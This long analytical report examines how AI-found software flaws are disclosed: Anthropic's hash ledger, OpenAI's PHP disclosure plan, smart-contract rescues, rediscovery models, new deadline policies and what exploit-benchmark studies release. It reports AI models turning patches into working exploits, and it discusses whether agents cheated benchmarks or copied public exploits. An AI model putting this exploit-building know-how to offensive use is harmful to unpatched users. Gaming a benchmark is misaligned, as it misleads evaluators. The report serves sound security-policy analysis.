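1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format. The document names the project and the location of the flaw, describes the problem and how to reproduce it, and includes severity ratings and a hash of the proof of concept.
2. Anthropic computes the document's hash and publishes it with a date. Readers can see that a finding exists but not which program it affects.
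3. Once it has reported the flaw to the maintainer, Anthropic adds the report's status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
4. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw and normally releases the original document.
5. Anyone can now compute the document's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic must have had that exact document when it published the hash.

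This works only if outsiders can't guess the document. Otherwise, someone who suspected a particular flaw could write likely descriptions and hash each one until one matched. Including a long technical description and the hash of a proof of concept makes such guessing infeasible in practice.

The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so outsiders should date the hash from the first saved copy of the ledger that contains it. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that a model found it or that anyone told the maintainer. To check those claims, readers need the maintainer's advisory or patch.

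The ledger is also incomplete. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, which stops it from quietly deleting a finding that turns out to be wrong. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, and never learn what the finding was. The ledger is still much better than asking the public to trust a number, and it reveals almost nothing that attackers could use.

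### Who is told first

Researchers who find a flaw in a single program usually need to tell only one maintainer. A flaw in PHP, which about 70 per cent of websites use, also concerns Linux distributions, hosting companies and firewall vendors, who all need time to prepare. OpenAI proposed a plan for such cases in October 2026, after helping with the two PHP flaws that Hacktron later used in its informal test.

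The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. It asked the security firm Calif to audit the language, and Calif started on 30 July 2026 with OpenAI's tools. On 11 August, Calif found a way to take over a server, and OpenAI's researchers identified the flaw the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Another firm, Wiz, began its own investigation on 19 August and reported its findings five days later, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. The repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's core.

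Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* sets out the five stages of OpenAI's plan. In the first, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use advanced models to look for ways around the fix. In the second, affected organisations get a head start, so that distributors can adapt the fix to older releases and security vendors can write rules to block attacks. Governments become involved in the third stage. In the fourth, once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, the maintainers inform a wider group of distributors, hosting providers and operators. The fifth begins when the patch is released and consists of public guidance and help with installing it.

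OpenAI proposes three criteria for early access: the organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, to avoid favouring the finder's partners. Each recipient gets only what its job requires, which may be signs of an attack to look for in its logs or a working exploit. Maintainers make the final decision.

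Leaving the decision to maintainers is right in principle, because they know the software and who depends on it, but it adds to their work. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). A team that size can't easily judge which hosting companies would keep a flaw secret.

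The PHP release showed that the plan was vulnerable to early disclosure. The foundation had scheduled the release for 22 October, but moved it forward by a day after the CVE numbers began to circulate online on 20 October. One person who had posted about the flaws said they had been told there was no embargo by a contact, who had heard the same from someone else (the apology is in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*). Calif accidentally released a demonstration video, and the software company Chainguard published its fix more than six hours early.

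OpenAI's third criterion covers whether a recipient can handle sensitive information, but the consultant was at least two steps removed from anyone who knew the terms. Attaching written terms to every copy of the warning would have been an easy precaution, though it might not have stopped a deliberate leak. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the numbers circulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that nobody knows how the attacker learned of them. The attacker may have learned of them through a leak or found them independently, since three teams had found the problem within two weeks in August.

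Copy Fail had the opposite problem, because the distributors who had to deliver the fix were not told about the flaw. Together, the two cases suggest that distributors need early notice, but that each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. OpenAI hasn't decided how to weigh early notice against that risk and is asking maintainers and operators for their views.

### Software that nobody can patch

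All of this assumes that someone will eventually release a fix and that users can install it. Even for PHP, versions 8.1 and older received no official patch. OpenAI has asked for views on how to fix such versions, and on whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems they own or are allowed to manage but can no longer log in to.

Smart contracts are a harder case because their code is usually public and often can't be changed once it is on the blockchain, their developers may be anonymous, and a flaw can let an attacker take money immediately. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study of whether AI agents could exploit smart contracts. They ran every attack on a simulated blockchain, a local copy of the real one frozen at a chosen moment.

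Their benchmark consisted of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. To avoid flaws that the models might remember, the researchers also copied 2,849 recent contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings. The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, so a thief would have made very little profit. The isolation worked as intended, but the contracts were also live on the real blockchain and held other people's money.

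The first flaw let anyone inflate their own balance of a token and sell the extra tokens. The researchers wrote to the developers using contact details in the source code and got no reply. They then began working with SEAL, a group that responds to security emergencies in cryptocurrency, to rescue the money. Before they had finished, an anonymous outsider withdrew all the funds at risk and returned them to their owners.

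The second flaw let anyone claim fees that belonged to the creators of certain tokens. The researchers found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the agent found the flaw, an attacker who had discovered it independently took about $1,000.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure was of little use here because there was no maintainer to write a fix, and a public warning would have helped thieves find the flaw. The remaining option was a rescue, in which someone exploits the flaw before a thief does and returns the money. This worked for the first contract, but it meant using an exploit on a live system without the operator's permission, which sandboxed testing is meant to avoid. OpenAI's question about patching a system through its own vulnerability is easier to answer because it concerns systems that the patcher owns or is authorized to manage.

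Speed matters more here than in most disclosures. For reports from January 2027, Anthropic's policy is to aim to refer a flaw to an outside coordinator if the maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days. That is reasonable for a volunteer project, but the second contract was robbed in four days. Researchers who plan to scan copies of live contracts should therefore arrange beforehand whom to call if an agent finds a flaw, and decide whether they would support a rescue.

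## How long the details of a flaw stay private

For most of the past decade, the usual limit on keeping a reported flaw's details secret was 90 days, which Google's Project Zero adopted when it started in 2014. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced much shorter deadlines, arguing that AI has made secrecy less useful.

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, had already called the 90-day deadline obsolete earlier in the year. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions on which he thinks it rests:

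1. The finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.
2. Anyone else who finds it will take a while.
3. The maintainer can prepare a fix before attackers know what to look for.
4. After the fix comes out, attackers need days or weeks to turn it into an exploit.

Anand says that none of these assumptions still holds. The one about turning fixes into exploits has clearly weakened. The right length for a disclosure deadline depends heavily on how often two people find the same flaw, but that is harder to measure.

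### How often two people find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using private data that the research organisation RAND had access to. After a year, other people had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile.

A simple model turns this figure into a risk for any period. Suppose that independent finders turn up at a constant average rate of h per day. The chance that nobody else has found the flaw after T days is e^(−hT), so the chance that at least one other person has found it is:

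P = 1 − e^(−hT)

RAND's figure gives a daily rediscovery rate of h = −ln(0.943) ÷ 365, or about 0.00016. P, the chance that a second finder discovers the flaw, is then 1.4 per cent over 90 days and 0.5 per cent over 30. At that rate, a maintainer who needs three months to patch a flaw can take them with little risk to users. A 30-day deadline would lower P by only about one percentage point, and it would make public the details of every flaw still unpatched on day 30.

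Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found higher rates in the same year. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, on Schneier on Security, reports that people independently rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent of the flaws in their dataset within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9 per cent within 60 days, 20 per cent within 90 and just over 21 per cent within 120.

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's came from people who had kept them secret, and it counted a rediscovery only if someone made it public. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws in products such as Android and Chrome, where many people look for flaws and report them. Herr and Ablon (2017) warned in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the choice of period also matters. In RAND's data, for example, the exploits had an average life of 6.9 years. At a constant rate, 13.5 per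 cent would have become known each year, more than twice RAND's figure of 5.7 per cent.

The model does not fit all the Android figures. A constant rate that gives 20 per cent at 90 days predicts about 26 per cent at 120, well above what the study found. Perhaps some flaws are easy to find and several people find them quickly, while the rest stay hidden for years. Or people may stop reporting a flaw once the maintainer has fixed it, which would lower the later figures even if the flaw were no harder to find.

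These studies predate capable AI tools, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate since. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that its bug bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but a large increase in reports of all kinds could explain much of the rise in that count. If h had risen fifteenfold from RAND's level, the chance of rediscovery would be about 20 per cent over 90 days and 7 per cent over 30. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figures.

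Anand's main example is much more extreme. In April he reported a flaw that let customers of an online store buy goods without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Ten further finders in 42 days gives an h of about 0.24, or an even chance of a second finder within three days. But this was one flaw, apparently easy to find, and Anand chose it because it was striking.

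A small experiment suggests that harder flaws are still difficult to rediscover. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six public bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. GPT-5.5's 18 attempts cost $61 in total, so repeated attempts are cheap. But six bugs are too few to estimate a rediscovery rate, and an attacker would also have to choose where to look.

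The table shows how the assumed rate changes the chance that someone else finds a flaw during the period of secrecy.

| Assumed rate | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart: 5.7% in a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, all products: 20% in a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, Android: 20% in 90 days | 7.2% | 13.8% | 20% |
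| Hypothetical: 50% in 90 days | 20.6% | 37.0% | 50% |
| Anand's online store: ten finders in 42 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 does little to lower the chance of rediscovery at either end of this range. If rediscovery is rare, the risk is already low, and if ten people find a flaw within six weeks, 30 days is also far too long. The cut helps most when h is about 1.8 per cent a day, lowering the chance of rediscovery from 81 to 42 per cent.

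Almost all this evidence covers only people who reported what they found. Users are harmed only if a finder attacks them or sells the flaw to someone who does. Anand's worry that others found the store's flaw and kept quiet is reasonable, but no published data show how many people keep quiet for each one who reports.

### Bursts of finders and broken embargoes

Several people may also find the same flaw at about the same time. Anand quotes a public post by a person who sorts incoming reports, who wrote that after someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, many nearly identical reports follow within days. The three teams that found the PHP problem within two weeks in August 2026 fit this pattern. This probably happens because many people run the same new model on the same code. If so, h is highest just after a capable model comes out, and the first few weeks of secrecy are the most dangerous.

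A leak can also end the secrecy. The model can include this by adding the daily rate of leaks to h, and that rate presumably rises with the number of people who know. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two leaks in two months, both of flaws found by the security firm Calif. The PHP flaws leaked in October. On 17 November, Calif announced that news of Java4Shell, a flaw in the widely used OpenJDK version of Java, had leaked and that the firm was publishing early.

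Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes the same afternoon, so the maintainers had benefited from the period of secrecy. Their users had less time and had to replace Java everywhere it was installed, including inside containers. But the publication also described a setting they could use straight away to turn off the faulty code. Calif withheld its exploits for specific applications.

Dirty Frag and Copy Fail, the two Linux flaws of spring 2026, are weaker evidence of rediscovery than Anand suggests. The Decoder reports that third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw broke Dirty Frag's five-day embargo within hours. But the developer who broke the embargo had spotted a related flaw in a public code change, so the case mainly shows how hard it is to keep a flaw secret once its fix is public.

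Nobody else has claimed to have found Copy Fail, and Theori published it 37 days after reporting it, well before a 90-day deadline would have expired. A shorter deadline would not have helped the distributors, because nobody had told them about the flaw. Under a strict 30-day rule, Theori would have published on 22 April, eight days before patches began to reach most users.

### From a patch to an exploit

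Attackers can find a repaired flaw by comparing the program before and after the repair. This used to take skilled people a long time. Even when they already knew the flaw, the developers whose exploits RAND studied needed a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Anand tested the change on a set of patches for React, a popular framework for building websites. He had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. The exploit could only make a site unavailable, which is usually easier than taking control of it.

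In a more systematic test, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, Anthropic gave six Claude models the patches for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two exploits. Mythos Preview's first exploit took less than an hour, and Mozilla shipped the corrected version of Firefox 18 days after the patch for that flaw became public.

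The company also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel without giving the models the source code. Mythos Preview worked out 18 of them in under six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. It was the only model to gain full control of the system from an ordinary account. Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in showing that they are powerful, but others can now do similar work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with several authors from the US standards agency NIST, cites a demonstration in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built attacks on six Firefox releases from public information.

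It is less clear that real attacks have become faster. *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports figures from the Zero Day Clock, a site run by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. By the site's figures, the mean time from a flaw's discovery to its exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The share of flaws already under attack when they became public rose from 31 to 73 per cent.

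These averages probably exaggerate the change, because the site counts only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A flaw from 2021 has had five years to enter the data, while one from this autumn can appear only if attackers used it within weeks. This would make recent times to exploitation look short even if attackers had not changed. It may also explain why the site shows no exploited flaw from 2026 that went unused for more than six weeks.

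Lbath and colleagues reduce this problem by including, for every year, only flaws that the US agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of the CVE record. The median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each year's listings came on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026 than in earlier years. However, the catalogue contains only attacks that CISA knows about, and the comparison stops with records from mid-July.

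In Mandiant's figures, the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, then to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, which means attacks typically began before the patch. Most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused that part.

Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the flat record. Defenders may have dealt with many more flaws at the same pace, or attackers may not yet be using these systems widely enough to affect the record. In either case, keeping the details secret for a month after a patch now offers less protection against a capable attacker. Secrecy may still hinder people who lack the skill or the tools, but users benefit only if they install the patch in time. The preprint cites a finding that a patch for ordinary office software can take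 more than six months to reach 90 per cent of a company's machines.

### How the deadlines changed

Project Zero has revised its 90-day rule several times. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors who were about to release a fix. Until 2020, Project Zero published a flaw's details after 90 days or once the vendor had fixed it, so a quick fix could make the details public sooner, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

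For flaws reported on or after 1 January 2020, Project Zero kept the details private for the full 90 days by default, even when a fix came early. Vendors were already fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported within the deadline, according to Security Magazine. The team hoped vendors would fix flaws sooner so that users had more time to update before the details came out. Willis (2021) reported that the team saw no significant change in how long patches took, and that vendors still worried about details appearing before most users had updated.

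Project Zero adopted its "90+30" rule in 2021. It gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and published the details 30 days after the patch, or on day 90 if there was no patch by then. Vendors who could finish by day 104 could still get a grace period. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days, again with 30 more days for users to update, according to Project Zero.

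In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial aimed at people downstream of the vendor. About a week after reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor and product and publish the report date and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Distributors and customers then know to expect a fix, but attackers also know which product to examine. That was probably a small risk when examining a product took months, and it is a larger one now.

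Help Net Security reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that on 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with one called "Full X". The team now publishes a flaw's details X days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. X starts at 90 and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The new policy drops both the 30 days for users to update and the 14-day grace period.

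Three exceptions remain. Flaws that attackers are using fall under a separate Google policy, Project Zero may publish early if others have already released the details, and a vendor may ask it to publish. Project Zero may also allow more time for hardware flaws, as it has in rare cases such as Spectre and Meltdown.

Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero gave workload as one of the reasons. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Those negotiations often took several rounds before the team and the vendor agreed that a flaw was fixed. The team also assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears, which Silvanovich called "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

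Three days later, Anthropic announced its own change, which applies to reports it makes on or after 1 January 2027. It will aim to publish high-severity and critical flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic may grant another 14 days to a maintainer who asks and is making progress. If attackers are using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

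According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing the full technical details, down from 45 days in its previous terms. Project Zero no longer has such a delay. Anthropic does not specify in its policy how much it will publish if a deadline passes without a patch. For critical infrastructure, or flaws in a technical standard that many products share, it will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

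OpenAI took the opposite approach in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025), which leaves timelines "open-ended by default", though the company may publish when it judges that to be in the public interest. OpenAI expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix. But the policy sets no deadline for slow vendors, a problem Google's security team had complained about in 2010.

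### One flaw under each policy

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on day 0 and the vendor releases a patch on day 47. Attackers are not using the flaw, and nobody leaks it.

| Policy | With a patch on day 47 | If no patch appears |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 | Details on day 77 | Details on day 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 90 | Details on day 90 | Details on day 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | Details on day 60 | Details on day 60 |
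| Project Zero, Full 30 | Details on day 30 | Details on day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Full details on day 92 | Details on day 90 |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | First details on day 30, full details on day 77 | Details on day 30 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | No set date | No set date |

Under Full 30, attackers could read about the flaw 17 days before users could install a patch. Under Anthropic's new policy, they could learn something about it just as early. A 14-day extension would move that to day 44, still three days before the patch. If the flaw were of medium severity, Anthropic's deadline would be day 45, and an extension would be long enough for the patch to arrive first.

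In this example, Full 90 gives the vendor's users 43 days to update, instead of the 30 they would have had under 90+30. If a vendor patches on day 83, its users get only seven days. Full 90 therefore rewards early patches in a way that 90+30 did not. The 2020 version also tried to do this, without much success. Any real pressure on vendors will probably come from the later cuts to 60 and 30 days.

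The example assumes the patch arrives on day 47 whatever the deadline. A shorter deadline is meant to bring the patch forward, but it is uncertain whether it would. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. Lbath and colleagues found that the initiative's median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

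Those medians are close to the deadline. Vendors may work to whatever date they have, or they may need that long. If they need that long, Full 30 will expose more than half of such flaws before a fix exists. Google's Chrome team is faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for flaws that outsiders report. It fixed those whose records name an AI system as the finder in 16 to 26 days, which is some evidence that a well-staffed vendor can meet a 30-day deadline.

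### Unfixed flaws and tired maintainers

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They mainly feared that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also said that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones, and that vendors who couldn't meet it might stop trying.

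Project Zero's answer is the staged timetable, which gives vendors over a year to prepare for the 30-day deadline. It also argues that secrecy is worth less than it was, because attackers are now more likely to find the flaw anyway. That argument depends on h. At the Android rate of 2017, a vendor who needs 90 days faces a 13 per cent chance that someone else finds the flaw between day 30 and day 90. Under Full 30, everyone has the details for those 60 days. Publication could still be better for users if they can protect themselves in the meantime, as they could with Java4Shell, but with many flaws they can't.

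Google applies a more lenient rule to its own products. From December 2026, its bug bounty programme will automatically publish reports that earned at least $10,000 once 30 days have passed since the fix. Project Zero now calls the same delay ineffective for other companies. The two teams have different aims, and the bounty rule does not stop outside researchers from publishing on their own schedule, but other vendors could fairly ask why their users don't get the same month to update.

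Volunteer projects have fewer people than vendors do, and security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. Both remarks appear in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

Silvanovich's record is impressive, but it reflects careful reports from a small expert team. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes and found that maintainers had fixed 58 to 94 per cent of selected reports and 5 to 26 per cent of those that arrived in bulk. Maintainers had fixed 25 per cent of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 5 per cent of those Anthropic had sent directly. The programmes differ in the age and quality of their reports, so the method of sending them can't explain the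 whole difference in fix rates. A 30-day deadline is realistic for a project that receives one good report but much less so for one that receives dozens.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said in November that his project had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. Anthropic has partly addressed the problem of such reports by not applying the new deadlines to findings that no person has reviewed.

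### Whether severity should matter

Anthropic gives maintainers less time for severe flaws, while Project Zero gives the same time for every flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Project Zero reasons that severity affects how much damage a flaw could do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. The team says it reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security, so it handles fewer minor ones.

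Project Zero is right that severity does not obviously favour a shorter deadline. A severe flaw does more harm both if attackers find it during the embargo and if the finder publishes it before a fix exists. If severity doubled both harms, the best deadline would stay the same. The two harms may not grow equally, though, because attackers presumably put more effort into looking for flaws that would let them take over a machine.

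The argument for Anthropic's approach is that deadlines that vary with severity encourage a team that cannot fix everything within 30 days to fix the worst flaws first. Equal deadlines produce the distortion that vendors described to Project Zero. The drawback is that the two sides must agree on a severity rating, and both AI tools and people make mistakes. Anthropic will generally defer to the maintainer's rating, which avoids arguments but lets a reluctant maintainer gain 15 days by calling a flaw moderate.

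### Anthropic's overdue reports

A deadline puts pressure on maintainers only if they expect the finder to keep to it. In its November announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some high-severity and critical flaws that were past its existing 90-day limit. It gave their maintainers 30 more days.

Anthropic did not say how many flaws this involved. There could be hundreds, because by late May it had reported more than twice as many findings as maintainers had patched by November, though some of the unpatched findings were minor, false or duplicates.

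A week before that announcement, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck published a critical review of Anthropic's results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he examined the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The ledger listed 217 of the remaining 5,276 as fixed. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings since September, but the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15.

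VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers are using, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. Its figures come from a public ledger that anyone can check, but they are uncertain. Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 patched findings, nearly three times Garrity's number, possibly because the ledger lags behind the dashboard. By either count, most of the reported findings remain unpatched.

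Garrity's complaint that Anthropic is overwhelming maintainers is a reason to give them more time, but the overdue reports are a reason to enforce deadlines more strictly. Anthropic had good reason to hesitate, since publishing many unpatched flaws at once would help attackers. But if it publishes them after the extra 30 days, users will face that danger anyway, and if it extends the deadline again, maintainers will have less reason to believe the new deadlines. Anthropic could have reduced the problem by reporting fewer flaws at a time.

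### Clocks set by law

Legal deadlines apply alongside these policies, but mostly to reports made to governments. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

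A researcher's private report does not trigger that deadline unless it shows that attackers are already using the flaw. In the example above, a vendor that discovered an attack on day 20 would have to warn the authorities by day 21, almost four weeks before its patch was ready. Anthropic's seven-day deadline would also apply if Anthropic had found the flaw and knew about the attack.

Under China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which took effect in September 2021, a company that provides such products has to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Finders generally may not publish a flaw before the company has a remedy, unless they have first consulted the company and the authorities. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's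 maker.

A researcher subject to the Chinese rules therefore couldn't simply publish an unfixed flaw on day 30. A laboratory elsewhere that reports a flaw to a company covered by those rules can expect the Chinese government to know about it by day 2, four weeks before the public would under a 30-day deadline.

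## What researchers release and what they withhold

A disclosure deadline sets when the details of a new flaw become public, but a study of AI agents also produces success rates, prompts, code, test environments, exploits and a log of everything the agent did. Each of these may help other people check the study, and some may also help an attacker.

| Material | What it gives a checker | What it gives an attacker |
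|---|---|---|
| Success rates | A comparison of models, if the scoring was sound | A hint about which model to use |
| Method | A way to judge whether the test measures what the paper claims | General ideas for building an agent |
| Prompts | A view of how much help the model had | Instructions that work, at least until models change |
| Agent code | The means to repeat the runs | A ready-made tool, though often a simple one |
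| Test environments | The means to try other agents and look for scoring errors | A place to practise |
| Exploits | Proof that an attack works | A working attack on any machine without the fix |
| Run logs | Evidence of whether the agent worked out the attack, copied it or cheated | Usually the exploit itself |
| Details of new flaws | Proof that the flaws are real and new | A target that users may be unable to patch |

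Run logs are the hardest material to decide whether to release. They are the best evidence of how an agent succeeded, but the log of a successful attack usually contains the exploit. In ExploitGym, for example, the scores don't show whether an agent used the intended flaw, so readers can check this only in the logs.

### Six studies compared

| Study | Published | Withheld | How others can get it |
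|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Success rates, names of the flaws, general design of the agent | Prompt, agent code, outputs | Prompt on request |
| Wang and colleagues, CyberGym | Tasks built from old flaws, prompts | Inputs that trigger new flaws | After a patch or 90 days |
| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | Results, method, outline of one exploit for an old flaw | Material on any new flaws or attack techniques | After a patch or 90 days |
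| Zhang and colleagues, MOBILECYBENCH | Harness, 13 environments, 495 checks, builds for five public flaws | Exploits, run logs, builds for other flaws | Builds as fixes come out |
| Heldt and colleagues | Anonymised scores, analysis scripts, a list of hashes | Target programs, exploits, patches, run logs, scoring rules | Controlled access on request |
| Jang and colleagues, KEX-bench | Implementation and evaluation materials | Windows images, which the licence does not let them share | Authorised users can build their own |

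Most of the differences in what teams release depend on whether the flaws they tested had already been patched. Maintainers had patched the flaws in CyberGym, ExploitGym and KEX-bench, so those teams mainly had to protect information about any new flaws their agents found. CyberGym's agents found 34, and maintainers had patched ten of them by the time of the paper. Heldt and colleagues tested agents on unpatched flaws and released almost nothing that an outsider could run.

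Zhang and colleagues released some, but not all, of the materials from their Android benchmark. While building and running it, they found 23 new flaws, of which maintainers had confirmed 12 and patched seven. Outsiders can use the published environments to test their own agents, but they can't check which flaw each of the original 124 successful runs exploited, because the team did not release the saved exploits or some of the builds. Outsiders can also read the scoring checks, some of which the team edited after agents had triggered them. The team says that no edit made a check accept more than before.

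Withholding the exploits probably protects users less than it seems to. The apps are open source, and even without the source code, the best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered a check in seven of the 13 apps when it attacked from another app on the same phone. An attacker with a similar model could recreate some of the withheld exploits. Withholding them until the fixes are out still makes sense, because not every attacker has such a model or wants to pay for the runs.

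Heldt and colleagues withheld the tests that outsiders would need to look for scoring errors. The team itself discarded two results from one 50-run experiment because of such errors.

Even fully public material can be expensive to use. Wang and colleagues estimate that running one model on all of CyberGym costs about $3,000, without the extra reasoning that improves some models' scores. They also offer a random subset of 300 tasks for teams with less money.

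### The prompt that OpenAI asked researchers to withhold

Fang and colleagues showed their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. OpenAI asked them not to release the prompt to the public, and they agreed. In their ethics statement, they argue that many papers on security and advanced AI leave out details for ethical reasons, and they cite the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 as an example.

The prompt was 1,056 tokens long, or several hundred words. The paper describes the prompt's general content, and the agent was a short program built on a publicly available framework. A competent attacker could probably have written a substitute, so withholding the prompt is unlikely to have made anyone much safer.

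Withholding details made the study harder to check. Fang and colleagues had the same problem with another team's agent, which seemed to perform much worse than theirs. They couldn't tell why because its details were not public, but they guessed that the prompt was largely responsible. Anyone who compared a new agent with Fang and colleagues' agent would have faced the same uncertainty.

OpenAI's request makes sense for a company worried about misuse. But OpenAI also made the only model that succeeded in the study, so the request gave it some influence over how closely outsiders could examine a result about its own product.

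### Did the agent write its own exploits?

Ten days after the paper's date, security researcher Chris Rohlf published an objection, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). The paper had named the flaws and listed web search among the agent's tools. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official NVD entries linked to them.

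The agent could therefore have found other people's exploits and run them. In Rohlf's view, GPT-4 was acting as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" and had not shown that it could write exploits. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that most of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff. That reasonably addresses the concern that the model had memorized the exploits, but not the possibility that the agent found them by searching.

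Rohlf also tested GPT-4 on one of the flaws himself, giving it only the CVE description. The model failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits included. This is weak evidence, since the test covered only one flaw and an agent with a command line might have found the missing detail by experimenting.

Rohlf's complaint about the missing material is stronger. Without the code, prompt or outputs, nobody outside the team could tell whether the agent had copied its exploits. He assumed the researchers had acted in good faith, but he didn't think releasing the material would have put anyone at risk. He seems right about the flaws that already had public exploits. For the others, the team could have removed the exploits from the logs or delayed publication.

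The run logs would probably have settled the matter, as the prompt alone would not, because they would show whether the agent opened a page containing an exploit. Repeating the runs with web search turned off would also have been a good test, but the paper does not report one.

The published results fit either explanation. GPT-4 did far worse without the CVE descriptions, which could be because it had less to reason from or because it didn't know which exploit to look up. One successful attack on a WordPress site took 100 steps, and the agent spent 70 of them finding its way around the site, the sort of tedious work that Rohlf thought language models were good at automating. But the nine other models exploited nothing in the same framework, so access to public exploits was not enough on its own. Fang and colleagues thought most of those models were much worse at using tools.

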